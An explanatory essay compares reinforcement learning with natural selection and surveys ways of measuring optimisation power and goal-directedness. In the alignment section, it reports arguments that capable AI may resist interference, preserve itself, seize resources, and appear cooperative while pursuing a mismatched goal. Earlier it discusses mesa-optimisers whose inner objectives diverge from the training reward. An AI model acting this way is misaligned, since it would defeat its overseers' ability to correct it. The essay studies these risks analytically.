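# Optimisation power, goal-directed behaviour and alignment

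## Training, natural selection and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. A program acts, a scoring rule assigns a number to the result, and an algorithm changes the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. Natural selection, the main source of adaptation in living things, also works by trial and error, but nobody assigns the scores. Organisms differ, some leave more offspring than others, and the traits that helped them do so spread. Both processes produce agents (things that act in an environment) by keeping the variants that do well.

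Because training resembles natural selection, AI researchers have asked whether a more powerful process of this kind produces agents that pursue goals more consistently, and whether trained agents do so more consistently than evolved organisms. The answer depends a good deal on what "more powerful" means.

### Reward and update

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is a theoretical paper on what training might produce. It describes a toy agent that has to find its way through mazes and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise.

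When this agent reaches a junction, its policy, the rule by which it maps its situation to an action, might give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each. The agent goes left, applies the policy again, and carries on until it reaches a door or runs out of time. If it reached a door, the training algorithm raises the probability of the moves it made on the way, so "left at this junction" goes from 0.50 to perhaps 0.51. After a failure, many versions of the algorithm lower those probabilities a little. Some of the moves made before a success are pointless detours, but detours also occur in failed attempts, so their probability rises little over many attempts. The agent then enters another maze with the updated policy. Each update is small, but training may consist of millions of them.

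What the updates push up is the expected return:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here π is the policy, r₁ to r_T are the rewards at each step of an attempt, and E is the average over mazes and over the randomness in the agent's choices. An agent that reaches a door in 30 mazes out of 100 has an expected return of 0.3. Expected return is the objective in this case, the quantity used to rank outcomes from better to worse.

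The formula above is a useful idealisation, but two complications matter later. First, the objective developers write down may miss much of what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, gives the example of language models, which developers train to predict the next word in a text while hoping for a product that gives accurate and helpful information. Second, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, doubts that reinforcement learning usually has a fixed objective. The algorithm often learns from data that older versions of the policy generated. It also often trains several models at once, such as an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how good they are, and each keeps changing the other's target.

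### Squirrels in winter

Natural selection requires only three conditions. *The selfish machine*, an essay on evolution and AI, lists them as the biologist Richard Lewontin set them out: individuals vary in their traits, offspring inherit those traits, and the traits affect survival and reproduction.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses squirrels to show how this works. Many ancestral squirrels starved in winter before they could mate in spring. Those with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived a little more often, and over many generations hoarding became innate.

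Nut-hiding can spread through a squirrel population without any squirrel knowing what winter is, because a slight survival advantage adds up over generations. As an invented example, suppose that one squirrel in ten hides nuts, that 60% of hiders survive each winter compared with 50% of the rest, and that the survivors breed equally well and have young that behave as they do. After one winter, hiders make up 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.45), or just under 12% of the population. Each further winter multiplies the ratio of hiders to non-hiders by 1.2, so hiders are about half of the population after twelve winters and about nine in ten after twenty-four.

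Biologists summarise all this with the notion of fitness, an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations. Sohl-Dickstein warns against treating fitness as literally the objective of natural selection, in the way that expected return is the objective of training. His example is runaway sexual selection, in which a male fiddler crab with a bigger claw may outbreed his rivals even while bigger claws make the species as a whole worse off. Evolution does not reliably increase any single quantity, and fitness is a device people use for reasoning about evolution's results.

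*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares AI developers to natural selection, since they reinforce behaviour they like without knowing which internal structures produce it. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, compares training to animal breeding instead. (Gradient descent is the standard algorithm for adjusting a neural network, in small steps that each improve its score.) Breeding does seem closer in one respect, because a breeder decides which trait counts and can change her mind between litters, as developers can between training runs. But a sheepdog doesn't herd in order to satisfy the breeder's criteria, any more than a squirrel hoards in order to spread its genes. So the breeding analogy changes who sets the objective and how closely they can watch, but doesn't by itself settle what the animal ends up pursuing.

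### Optimisation of an agent, and by an agent

An optimiser, in the broad sense, is any process or system that moves outcomes towards those that rank high on some objective. In the maze, the training algorithm optimises the agent by searching through possible policies for ones that earn reward. The agent may also be an optimiser, but this does not follow from its having been optimised.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the point with a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle very well because a designer did the optimising, searching through possible objects for one that would. Nothing inside the cap compares alternatives or looks for better ways of holding water.

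A maze-running agent could be like the cap, with a large stock of reflexes ("at a junction of this shape, turn left") that happen to lead to doors. Or it might build a map, work out where several routes would end, and take the one that leads to a door. If both versions reach doors equally often, they receive the same reward, so reward alone doesn't favour either. Only the planner is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' strict sense, which requires an internal search guided by an objective represented inside the system. They call the training algorithm the "base optimiser" and a planning agent of this kind a "mesa-optimiser", from a Greek word they translate as "below".

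The two optimisers also work at different times. Once training stops, the reward no longer directly affects what the agent does. A planning agent keeps searching for whatever its internal objective ranks highly, and that objective may not match the reward. If every door in the training mazes was red, an agent that looks for red things will have done as well as one that looks for doors. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to biology, though only as an analogy. Plants mostly carry out responses that evolution selected in advance, whereas humans plan, and their objectives are not evolution's. This is why people can build computers or decide against having children.

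Some people use a broader sense of "optimise", in which a thermostat optimises a little because it holds a room near a set temperature under a fair range of conditions. *The Road to Wanting*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that a thermostat doesn't predict consequences, search through possible actions or learn from what happens. Yet *Resources for Chapter 3*, by the same writers, uses behaviour alone to define what it means for an AI to "want" something. An AI wants an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whatever it feels, if anything. An observer who goes by behaviour and one who goes by internal structure can disagree about the same agent, and both can be right by their own definitions.

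### Three readings of "more capable optimisation"

The claim that more capable optimisation makes agents more goal-directed or more coherent can mean several things. An agent is more goal-directed when pursuit of a goal explains more of its behaviour, and more coherent when its behaviour is more consistent with one set of goals. Researchers have several competing measures of each property. Even with an agreed measure, the claim could be about the selection process, the agent or the size of the model.

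**A stronger selection process.** On this reading, the agent faces more selection pressure, such as ten million maze attempts instead of ten thousand, or more generations of squirrels facing harsher winters. The extra pressure may not produce a planner. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a system made of a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules that fairly consistently brings about some result, such as a tidy house, in the setting its designers had in mind. The system wouldn't look for new ways to get a tidy house, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent. If the training mazes are all alike, more training may only improve the agent's reflexes. If they vary too much for any set of reflexes to cover, stronger selection is more likely to produce a planner. So the answer probably depends on the environment as much as on the pressure.

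Capability is what an agent can achieve when it fully applies its abilities. It can change without further selection, for instance when an AI system is given better tools or more time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes capability from propensity, the tendency to use an ability in a certain way. Greater capability could plausibly make an agent either more or less coherent. An agent that can do more has more ways to undermine its own efforts, but it may also be better at noticing when it does so.

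In Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula, the capability an agent effectively brings to an objective is about equal to its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. On an invented scale, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently scores 8, while an agent with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently scores 30. The second agent is much less coherent but nearly four times as effective. If the formula is anywhere near right, success at a task is evidence about the product of capability and coherence, so we can't infer coherence from success alone.

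A larger neural network has more parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Its size describes the material that the selection process works on. Larger networks often perform better, but a small one trained for a long time can beat a large one trained briefly. Extra parameters leave room for a better planner, but also for many unrelated habits.

People easily confuse these readings. As an objective stand-in for a model's intelligence, Sohl-Dickstein suggests either the amount of computation used to train it or its number of parameters, as if the choice made little difference. In commercial AI the choice often seems not to matter, because companies tend to train their bigger models for longer and get more capable agents as a result. A trend across successive products therefore can't show which of the changes is responsible. Showing that requires an experiment that varies one of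 them and holds the others constant.

The readings also differ for living things, but in another way. An oak, an ant and a human all descend from a common ancestor, so selection has acted on their lineages for the same length of time, though not for the same number of generations. A longer history of selection therefore can't explain why a human is more able than an ant. A comparison between species is mostly a comparison between agents of different ability, not direct evidence about what more training does.

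### Why the question matters

Alignment is agreement between the goals an agent pursues and the goals its designers intend. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) also allow for alignment with parties other than the designers. They call an AI misaligned when it pursues objectives nobody intended it to have, which it may do very competently.

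A well-known argument, which Sohl-Dickstein summarises in four steps, holds that this could be catastrophic. First, AI systems will become as intelligent as the smartest humans. Second, they will become far more intelligent than any human or human institution. Third, they will then be extremely effective at achieving whatever goal they have. Fourth, if that goal differs even slightly from human values, disaster will follow, because taking control of people and resources helps achieve almost any goal. Uuk and colleagues explain the last step by noting that a sufficiently goal-directed agent tends to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, whatever its ultimate goal.

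Grace, who sets out the argument to look for holes in it, lists the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to be goal-directed: such systems are valuable to their owners, training may produce them without anyone intending it, and a partly goal-directed system may have reason to make itself more goal-directed. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a strong version of this view. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* they predict that as companies push AIs to get better at solving big problems, the AIs will become more "driven" as a matter of course.

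Sohl-Dickstein disputes the third step of his summary, which he thinks depends on an unstated assumption of "supercoherence", behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution. He sees little reason to expect this to come with intelligence. Humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves. Acting only to serve one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. He therefore proposed the reverse hypothesis, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and tried it out by asking acquaintances in neuroscience and machine learning to rank animals, people, institutions and AI models. If he is right, the failures of powerful AI would resemble industrial accidents, and its incoherence would be visible throughout its development.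 By contrast, a coherent system with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal and human interests diverged.

Critics mostly disputed what he concluded from this. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* asks the reader to imagine the US Congress, which is often inconsistent, with the power to achieve almost anything it wanted. It would still gather resources and protect its position well enough to be dangerous. The same post quotes Lauro Langosco, who would ask how much influence a system exerts on its environment instead of whether it is coherent or a mess. Too much influence, directed at an outcome humans can't choose, would be fatal even if the system were incoherent.

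This is a good objection to the reassurance. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that his own formula supports it, because an agent whose raw capability rises fast enough becomes more effective even as its coherence falls. The objection is much weaker against the hypothesis itself. Whether capable agents become more or less coherent still affects how they are likely to fail and how much warning anyone would get.

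The argument has since moved on to language models, where its terms still cause confusion. Researchers in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic took up the hypothesis in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which defines "incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that this has little to do with what most readers understand by the word. In the discussion under that critique, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the narrower term "cross-sample error-consistency" for what they had measured.

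## Optimisation power and how it is measured

### Scoring an outcome in bits

Imagine a maze with ten junctions, where an agent turns left or right at each one. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible routes, and the agent takes the shortest one to a door. Had it tossed a coin at every junction, it would have had one chance in 1,024 of doing so well. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring optimisation by this kind of improbability:

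optimisation power of x = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

P is a probability under a baseline that describes what would happen without any optimisation. In the simplest case all outcomes are equally likely, and P is the fraction of them that rank at least as high as x. Each extra bit means P is half as large, so x scores 1 bit if half of all outcomes rank at least as high, and 10 bits if 1 in 1,024 do.

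The score depends on the objective. Suppose the agent takes the same route, but the objective is to reach any door, and 256 of the routes lead to one. The shortest route now ties with 255 others, and its score drops to 2 bits. If the objective is to stay in the maze as long as possible, the shortest route is the worst and scores 0.

The score also depends on the baseline. Suppose the agent started with a habit of turning right three times out of four. If the shortest route is ten right turns, the agent would take it by habit alone about once in 18 attempts, so taking it scores about 4 bits. If the route is ten left turns, that falls to about once in a million attempts, and the score is 20 bits.

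Yudkowsky thinks people shift the baseline without noticing. A solution that seems obvious to a human doesn't impress other humans, although a chimpanzee might never find it. He suggests this is one reason people said AI had made no progress, since they were comparing machines with a competent person rather than with random behaviour. He concedes that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal to compare practical methods against.

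### What the score leaves out

In the discussion under *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader objected to the measure by comparing two tasks that each require a file of ten million bits. The first requires all the bits to be the same. Only two files qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second requires the file to play as a pleasant song. Far more files qualify, so success scores less, even though composing a song is hard and a few lines of code solve the first task. Yudkowsky replied that the uniform file would be the harder target for a searcher who could only guess at random and learn whether each guess had passed. This is a fair defence, but it means the score measures difficulty for a blind guesser, not for someone who understands the problem.

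The score also ignores effort. Someone who tries a thousand random options and keeps the best will usually score 10 or 11 bits, and a planner who works out an equally good option at the first attempt gets the same score. Another reader therefore wanted to separate power, which shows in the outcome, from effort or "optimization pressure", which depends on how the search works and the resources it uses. A reader of the 2012 repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, pointed out the problem with dividing bits by time, which is that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent.

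Some tasks have a low maximum score. An AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a vast observatory to check that the coin is gone. The formula also uses only a ranking of outcomes, so an outcome slightly better than everything in the baseline gets the same score as one that is enormously better. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains and doesn't equate it with a score in one domain.

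### Robust convergence

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) starts from what happens when something disturbs a system on its way to a result. His example is a short program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer after a similar change.

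Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states, its "basin of attraction", to a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap that Hubinger and colleagues discussed doesn't qualify either, because if a drop of water escapes from the bottle, nothing brings it back.

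This definition doesn't require a separate optimiser. A tree that loses a branch keeps growing towards its full size, although no single part of the tree does the optimising. Flint describes optimising systems by their robustness (which disturbances they withstand, and how large), their duality (how cleanly they divide into an optimiser and the thing it optimises) and their retargetability (whether a tiny change would make them move towards a different target).

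Flint's approach doesn't require working out what would have happened without the optimiser, which is often the hardest part of applying Yudkowsky's formula. However, it doesn't provide a single scale. A self-driving car may cope well if someone moves it to another street but fail completely if someone alters a few entries in its memory, and there is no obvious way to weigh one kind of robustness against the other.

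### Selection and control

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that people use "optimisation" for two different activities. In selection, a process tries out many options, gets feedback on each, and outputs the best it finds. The bad options it tries don't matter. In control, a system acts once. For example, a heat-seeking missile flies a single path, gets only partial feedback in flight, and can't take back a wrong turn.

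The distinction affects measurement because a selection process has explicit alternatives, so an observer can compare the final choice with one picked at random. A missile takes only one path, so anyone who wants to measure the missile's optimisation power must decide what it would have done without its guidance system, and different assumptions give different numbers of bits.

Demski counts natural selection as selection, and says it is much more powerful than a single filter because it repeats. He says he has no formal definition of selection and that evolution fits some of his criteria badly. In a living population, for example, every trial has real consequences while the search is still going on. He also notes that Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition of an optimiser excludes control because it requires an internal search. The definition therefore leaves out plants, which can achieve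 complicated things without searching through options.

### A ball, a thermostat and a chess program

If a valley is divided into 1,024 equal patches and a ball rolls into the lowest one, the result scores 10 bits against a baseline in which the ball is equally likely to lie on any patch. If the baseline includes gravity, the ball was always going to end up there, so the score is 0. Yudkowsky would probably prefer the second baseline, since he thinks talk of optimisation is only justified when no better description is available. Flint counts the ball as an optimising system because it returns to the bottom after a push, but a weak one because a small barrier will stop it. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system more robust. The ball is hardly a controller by Demski's criteria, because it has no sensors and nothing to act with.

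A thermostat has both. Suppose that an unheated room would be within a degree of the set temperature for one hour in sixteen. Finding it in that range at a random moment scores 4 bits. The hourly scores can't be added up to give 96 bits for a whole day, because rooms warm and cool slowly and the hours are therefore not independent. The baseline is also debatable, since the alternative to a thermostat might be a heater that runs all the time rather than an unheated room. In Flint's terms, the heated room recovers after someone opens a window, and turning the dial slightly gives it a new target, which no similarly small change would do for the ball. Demski treats the thermostat as a simple controller that does no searching.

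A chess program is both a controller and a selector. It is a controller because it gets one chance at each real game and every move counts, and a selector because it chooses each move by examining many possible ones. It can be a strong selector and a weak controller. If it misjudges positions, it may be very good at finding the moves it rates highly and still lose. The same kind of gap, between a measurable stand-in and what people want, matters for alignment. The program is also robust in Flint's sense, because it can answer an unexpected move and still win, and retargetable, because reversing the sign of its evaluation would make it play to lose.

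The chess program's score in bits depends almost entirely on the baseline. If the baseline player would win half its games against the same opponent, a win scores 1 bit. If it moves at random and would win one game in a million, a win scores about 20 bits. With the first baseline, the ball on its 1,024 patches scores higher than the chess program. Scores in bits are only comparable between systems that share an objective and a baseline. Even then, they don't show whether a system is pursuing a goal, which has to be measured separately.

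### How much selection can add to a genome

The same difficulty arises when asking whether evolution or training is the stronger optimiser. Fitness and reward are different objectives, and random DNA is a different baseline from a network with random parameters. An easier question to answer is how much information each process can add to the agents it shapes.

For evolution, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, compare what happens under selection with what would happen if only the other forces, such as mutation and chance, were at work. They define the information that selection has added as

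D = Σ ψ(u) log₂ [ψ(u) / φ(u)]

where ψ(u) is the probability of a state u with selection, φ(u) is its probability without selection, and the sum runs over all possible states. Suppose that selection settles the DNA letter at each of five sites. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence would match at all five sites once in 4⁵, or 1,024, cases, and D is 10 bits. In this simple case D is the same as Yudkowsky's score, with evolution minus selection as the baseline.

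As Hledík and colleagues explain, Motoo Kimura in 1961 and Robert Worden in 1995 concluded that a population can't gain more information per generation than the "cost" of selection, which measures how unequally its members reproduce. If those that breed do so equally, the cost is 1 bit when only half the population breeds and 2 bits when only a quarter does. On this view, for a given cost, the limit is the same for a population of a million as for a population of a hundred.

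David MacKay argued in 2003 that recombination, the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, lets a population exceed such limits. Without recombination, selection can only favour or reject whole genomes, so two helpful mutations that arise in different lineages compete with each other. Recombination allows a descendant to inherit both, and selection can act on many sites at once.

Hledík and colleagues then proved a more general bound. The information gained in one generation is at most

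ΔD ≤ k × N × C

where N is the population size, C is the average cost in bits, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 when selection acts on both parents. This is up to N times higher than the early limits. The reason is that each member of the next generation is a separate draw from the possible parents, and a slight bias in thousands of draws adds up.

In the earlier invented example, C was about 0.0024 bits when one squirrel in ten hid nuts and hiders survived slightly more often. The early limits would allow a gain of only that much per generation, while the newer bound allows nearly 5 bits for 1,000 breeding squirrels with selection on both parents.

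Weak selection can add up to N bits of information per bit of C, but drastic selection adds fewer. If one animal among 1,024 carries a helpful variant and only that animal breeds, the variant takes over in a single generation. That adds 10 bits, but C is also 10 bits, so the population gains only 1 bit per bit of C.

Hledík and colleagues also give an example with roughly human values. With an effective population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03, selection could add at most 600 bits per generation, or 600 million bits in a million generations, which is a tenth of the human genome's maximum capacity. They doubt that selection added this much, because some of it was probably stronger and so less efficient, and because changing conditions can undo earlier adaptation.

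### How much a reward can teach

A reward that only reports success or failure can't convey more than 1 bit per attempt. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This reaches 1 bit when the agent succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1% it is about 0.08 bits, because a success would give 6.6 bits but 99 attempts in 100 end in the expected failure, which gives almost none.

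A language model can write a great deal before it receives that bit. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model gains about 3 bits from each token (a word or part of a word) during pre-training, when it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model gains at most 1 bit from a whole attempt, which may take more than 10,000 tokens on a hard reasoning problem and perhaps a million on a long software task.

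Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model could learn. Developers can raise them by giving partial credit, and feedback in words could convey even more. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, a 2025 paper, gives the example of an agent guessing how a biased coin will land. Telling the agent "miss" gives it one bit, but also telling it that its guess was too optimistic and that the coin seems to favour tails gives it considerably more information.

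### Which is the stronger optimiser?

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates the information in the training run of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero. The run had 10,400 updates, each based on 512 attempts at problems. If each attempt provides at most 1 bit, the whole run provides at most 5.3 million bits. The table compares this run with the evolutionary example from Hledík and colleagues, treating each organism's life as one trial.

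| What is counted | Evolution, roughly human numbers | R1-Zero's reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 10 billion lives | 5.3 million attempts |
| Most information per trial | 0.06 bits | 1 bit |
| Most information per round | 600 bits per generation | 512 bits per update |
| Most information in total | 600 million bits | 5.3 million bits |

Reinforcement learning is ahead of evolution per trial when the model succeeds reasonably often, but at a 1% success rate its advantage almost disappears. The two are nearly level per round, and evolution is ahead in total by a factor of more than a hundred. These rankings depend on convenient assumptions. The evolutionary figures assume a particular amount of variation in fitness, and a million generations is an arbitrary stretch of time.

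Reinforcement learning gets far more information than evolution from the same amount of computation. An evolutionary trial takes a whole life, perhaps 25 years of activity in a human brain, while a language model may finish an attempt in minutes. There is no agreed way to count the computation in a life, but the conclusion holds on any plausible estimate.

Including pre-training changes the ranking again. Ord estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, learned from about 10 trillion tokens. At 3 bits each, that is 30 trillion bits, or 5,000 times the most a human genome could hold. But most of that information concerned the wording of texts and had little to do with success at any particular task. Whether evolution is the stronger optimiser therefore depends on whether "training" means the reward stage or the whole process, and on what one divides the bits by.

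### Why a few bits can go a long way

Rewards convey so little information that the success of reinforcement learning in language models is puzzling. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, points out that models sometimes improve a great deal within ten updates. It suggests that the relevance of the bits matters, since the reward is entirely about the task, while most of what a model learns by predicting text is irrelevant to it. If the number of bits were decisive, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts should work much better than reinforcement learning, because imitation gives the model a signal on every token. In fact it works less well, which supports the essay's suggestion.

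Experiments from earlier in 2026 show how small a change reinforcement learning can make to a model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) used it to adjust only 13 parameters, or 208 bits of storage, in an 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5. The model then got 91% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Supervised training, in which a model learns from worked examples, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained small add-ons that made models copy versions of themselves that had already been through reinforcement learning. With only 100 problems and add-ons less than 0.5% the size of the original model, the copies matched the accuracy of those versions.

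Qwen2.5's pre-training data had already improved its mathematics, so this result doesn't show that 208 bits can teach a model mathematics. Thinking Machines mostly avoided Qwen2.5 in tests of this kind because that earlier improvement makes it hard to tell what the rewards added. Using Meta's Llama, they still found that updating about 3 million parameters worked as well as updating all 8 billion. The finding that reinforcement learning needs little storage therefore doesn't depend on Qwen, although 3 million parameters is far more than 13.

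A small update may also be hard to find, so the size of the final change is a poor guide to how much searching it took. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a model with many adjustable parameters, then had a second model with very few adjustable parameters learn from it token by token. The second model kept 84–97% of the first one's performance, although its update was on average nearly 15,000 times more compressible. On mathematics, this method gave 10% more reward than training the small update directly by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps.

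*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) measures the steps within a single attempt in bits. If a model has a probability p of eventually reaching the right answer, the paper treats −log₂ p as the number of bits it still needs. A line of reasoning that raises the probability from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2 has supplied 9 of the 10 bits. Training tends to reinforce the steps that supply the most bits. This measure is close to Yudkowsky's, but its baseline is what the current model would do rather than random text.

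Relative to random text, a correct proof might measure thousands of bits of optimisation, nearly all of them from pre-training. A few bits of feedback can still determine whether the model produces the proof. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing between finished training runs: picking the best of eight conveys at most 3 bits, but their scores can differ widely.

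An impressive result from a language model is weak evidence that rewards have shaped it heavily, because much of its ability may come from pre-training. Such a result is stronger evidence in agents such as DeepMind's Atari players, which had no pre-training. Rewards had to supply far more of what these agents learned, and they needed enormous numbers of attempts to learn even simple games.

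## Goal-directedness and how it is measured

### Goals as a way of predicting

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An opponent could use the laws of physics to trace the electrical activity through the machine, which would work in principle but be hopelessly slow. They could follow the program line by line, assuming that it runs as designed. Or they could assume that the computer aims to win, work out its best move and expect that one. Dennett calls the third method the intentional stance. It was the only practical method against the best programs of 1971, because even their designers could no longer follow them step by step.

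On Dennett's view, an observer may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. This works for animals as well as chess computers. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict where it will go without knowing anything about its brain. Dennett didn't think it mattered whether a chess computer "really" has desires, since the predictions are the same either way.

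Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably across many situations has beliefs in the fullest sense. He considered this an objective fact about the system, but one that only someone using the method can discover.

Dennett's method of treating a system as an agent works a little on almost everything. He applies it to clams, thermostats and apple trees, some varieties of which are more "cautious" than others about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best. A yes-or-no test would therefore count far too many things as agents. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on what Dennett's view means for AI, recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an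 agent, instead of whether it is one, and answering that requires a numerical measure.

### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned Dennett's idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Its example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse notices which side the cheese is on, then moves one way. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

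The calculation starts with a causal model, a diagram of what affects what. The position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and the position and move together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The observer then proposes a goal, expressed as a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. In this example, the mouse gets +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it.

Next comes a prediction of how a mouse with that goal would behave. A perfect mouse would always go to the cheese, but an imperfect one might have the same goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every possible level of success, and for each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) Any further pattern in the behaviour would be an extra assumption that the goal doesn't justify. For the mouse, this gives

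P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β is a "rationality parameter". When β is 0 the mouse is tossing a coin, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more and more reliably. The observer picks whichever β best predicts the actual mouse. For the 80% mouse this is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which makes the predicted probability exactly 0.8.

The final step is to compare this prediction with a coin toss:

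score = average of ln P(the move the mouse made) − ln ½

The average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. The coin toss averages −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average is 0 and its score is 0.69. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, because knowing the goal doesn't help predict its moves.

Dividing these scores by 0.69 converts them into bits, so the perfect mouse scores 1 bit per choice and the 80% mouse about 0.28. Even in bits, they differ from optimisation power because they measure the mouse's policy rather than an outcome, which may be lucky. A random mouse that happens to find the cheese achieves 1 bit of optimisation power by Yudkowsky's formula, because half of all outcomes are as good, but its goal-directedness is still 0.

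A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a large negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result. They want to measure how unlikely it is that the behaviour is linked to the cheese by accident, and never reaching the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always reaching it. They note that giving negative scores to behaviour that does worse than chance would distinguish the two mice, but they leave out the sign for simplicity.

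### What the score depends on

Multiplying every utility by the same number does not change the score, which is useful because the units of utility are arbitrary. An agent scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. The maximum score, however, rises with the number of decisions. Ten left-or-right choices allow a score of up to 6.9, so a mouse in a long maze can outscore a mouse in a short one just because it makes more choices that could reveal its goal.

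If the observer has no particular goal in mind, an algorithm can search a family of utility functions and report the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure both with and without a specified goal on a simulated agent in a 4-by-10 grid, with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. Both scores fell as they made the agent act at random more often.

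They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent still behaved optimally, but its score for the official goal went down. More kinds of behaviour now led to success, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal square, so it looked like an agent that cared only about that square.

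An observer who searches for a goal after the fact can always find a trivial one, because any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation is a perfect maximiser of the goal "do exactly what this agent does". MacDermott and colleagues deal with this problem by letting the observer restrict goals to certain variables, such as the agent's position, and leave out its actions. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model against goals about the text it writes would be uninformative.

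The opposite mistake is to leave out the variable the agent steers. A mouse that ignores cheese but always runs to the warmer side of the grid will score 0 for cheese if the warm side varies independently of it. A low score therefore means that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal, but the agent may still have one involving a variable that was left out.

The score also applies only to the conditions in which the observer watched the agent. Two nearly identical agents can get very different scores if a different first move takes them into different parts of the environment.

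### Performance relative to ability

A mouse with a blocked nose might miss the cheese one time in five while trying as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted a measure that wouldn't hold this against it. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

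goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

"Actual" is the agent's average return on the task, "random" is the average return from random actions, and "full use" is the average return of an agent that fully uses the same abilities. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means the experimenter underestimated the agent's abilities.

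The table applies both measures to five invented mice. For the second measure, the return is the share of attempts in which the mouse gets the cheese.

| Mouse | Gets the cheese | Maximum entropy score | Capability-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect nose, always goes to the cheese | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| Perfect nose, often wanders off | 80% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Nose right 80% of the time, always follows it | 80% | 0.19 | 1 |
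| Perfect nose, moves at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect nose, always runs away | 0% | 0.69 | −1 |

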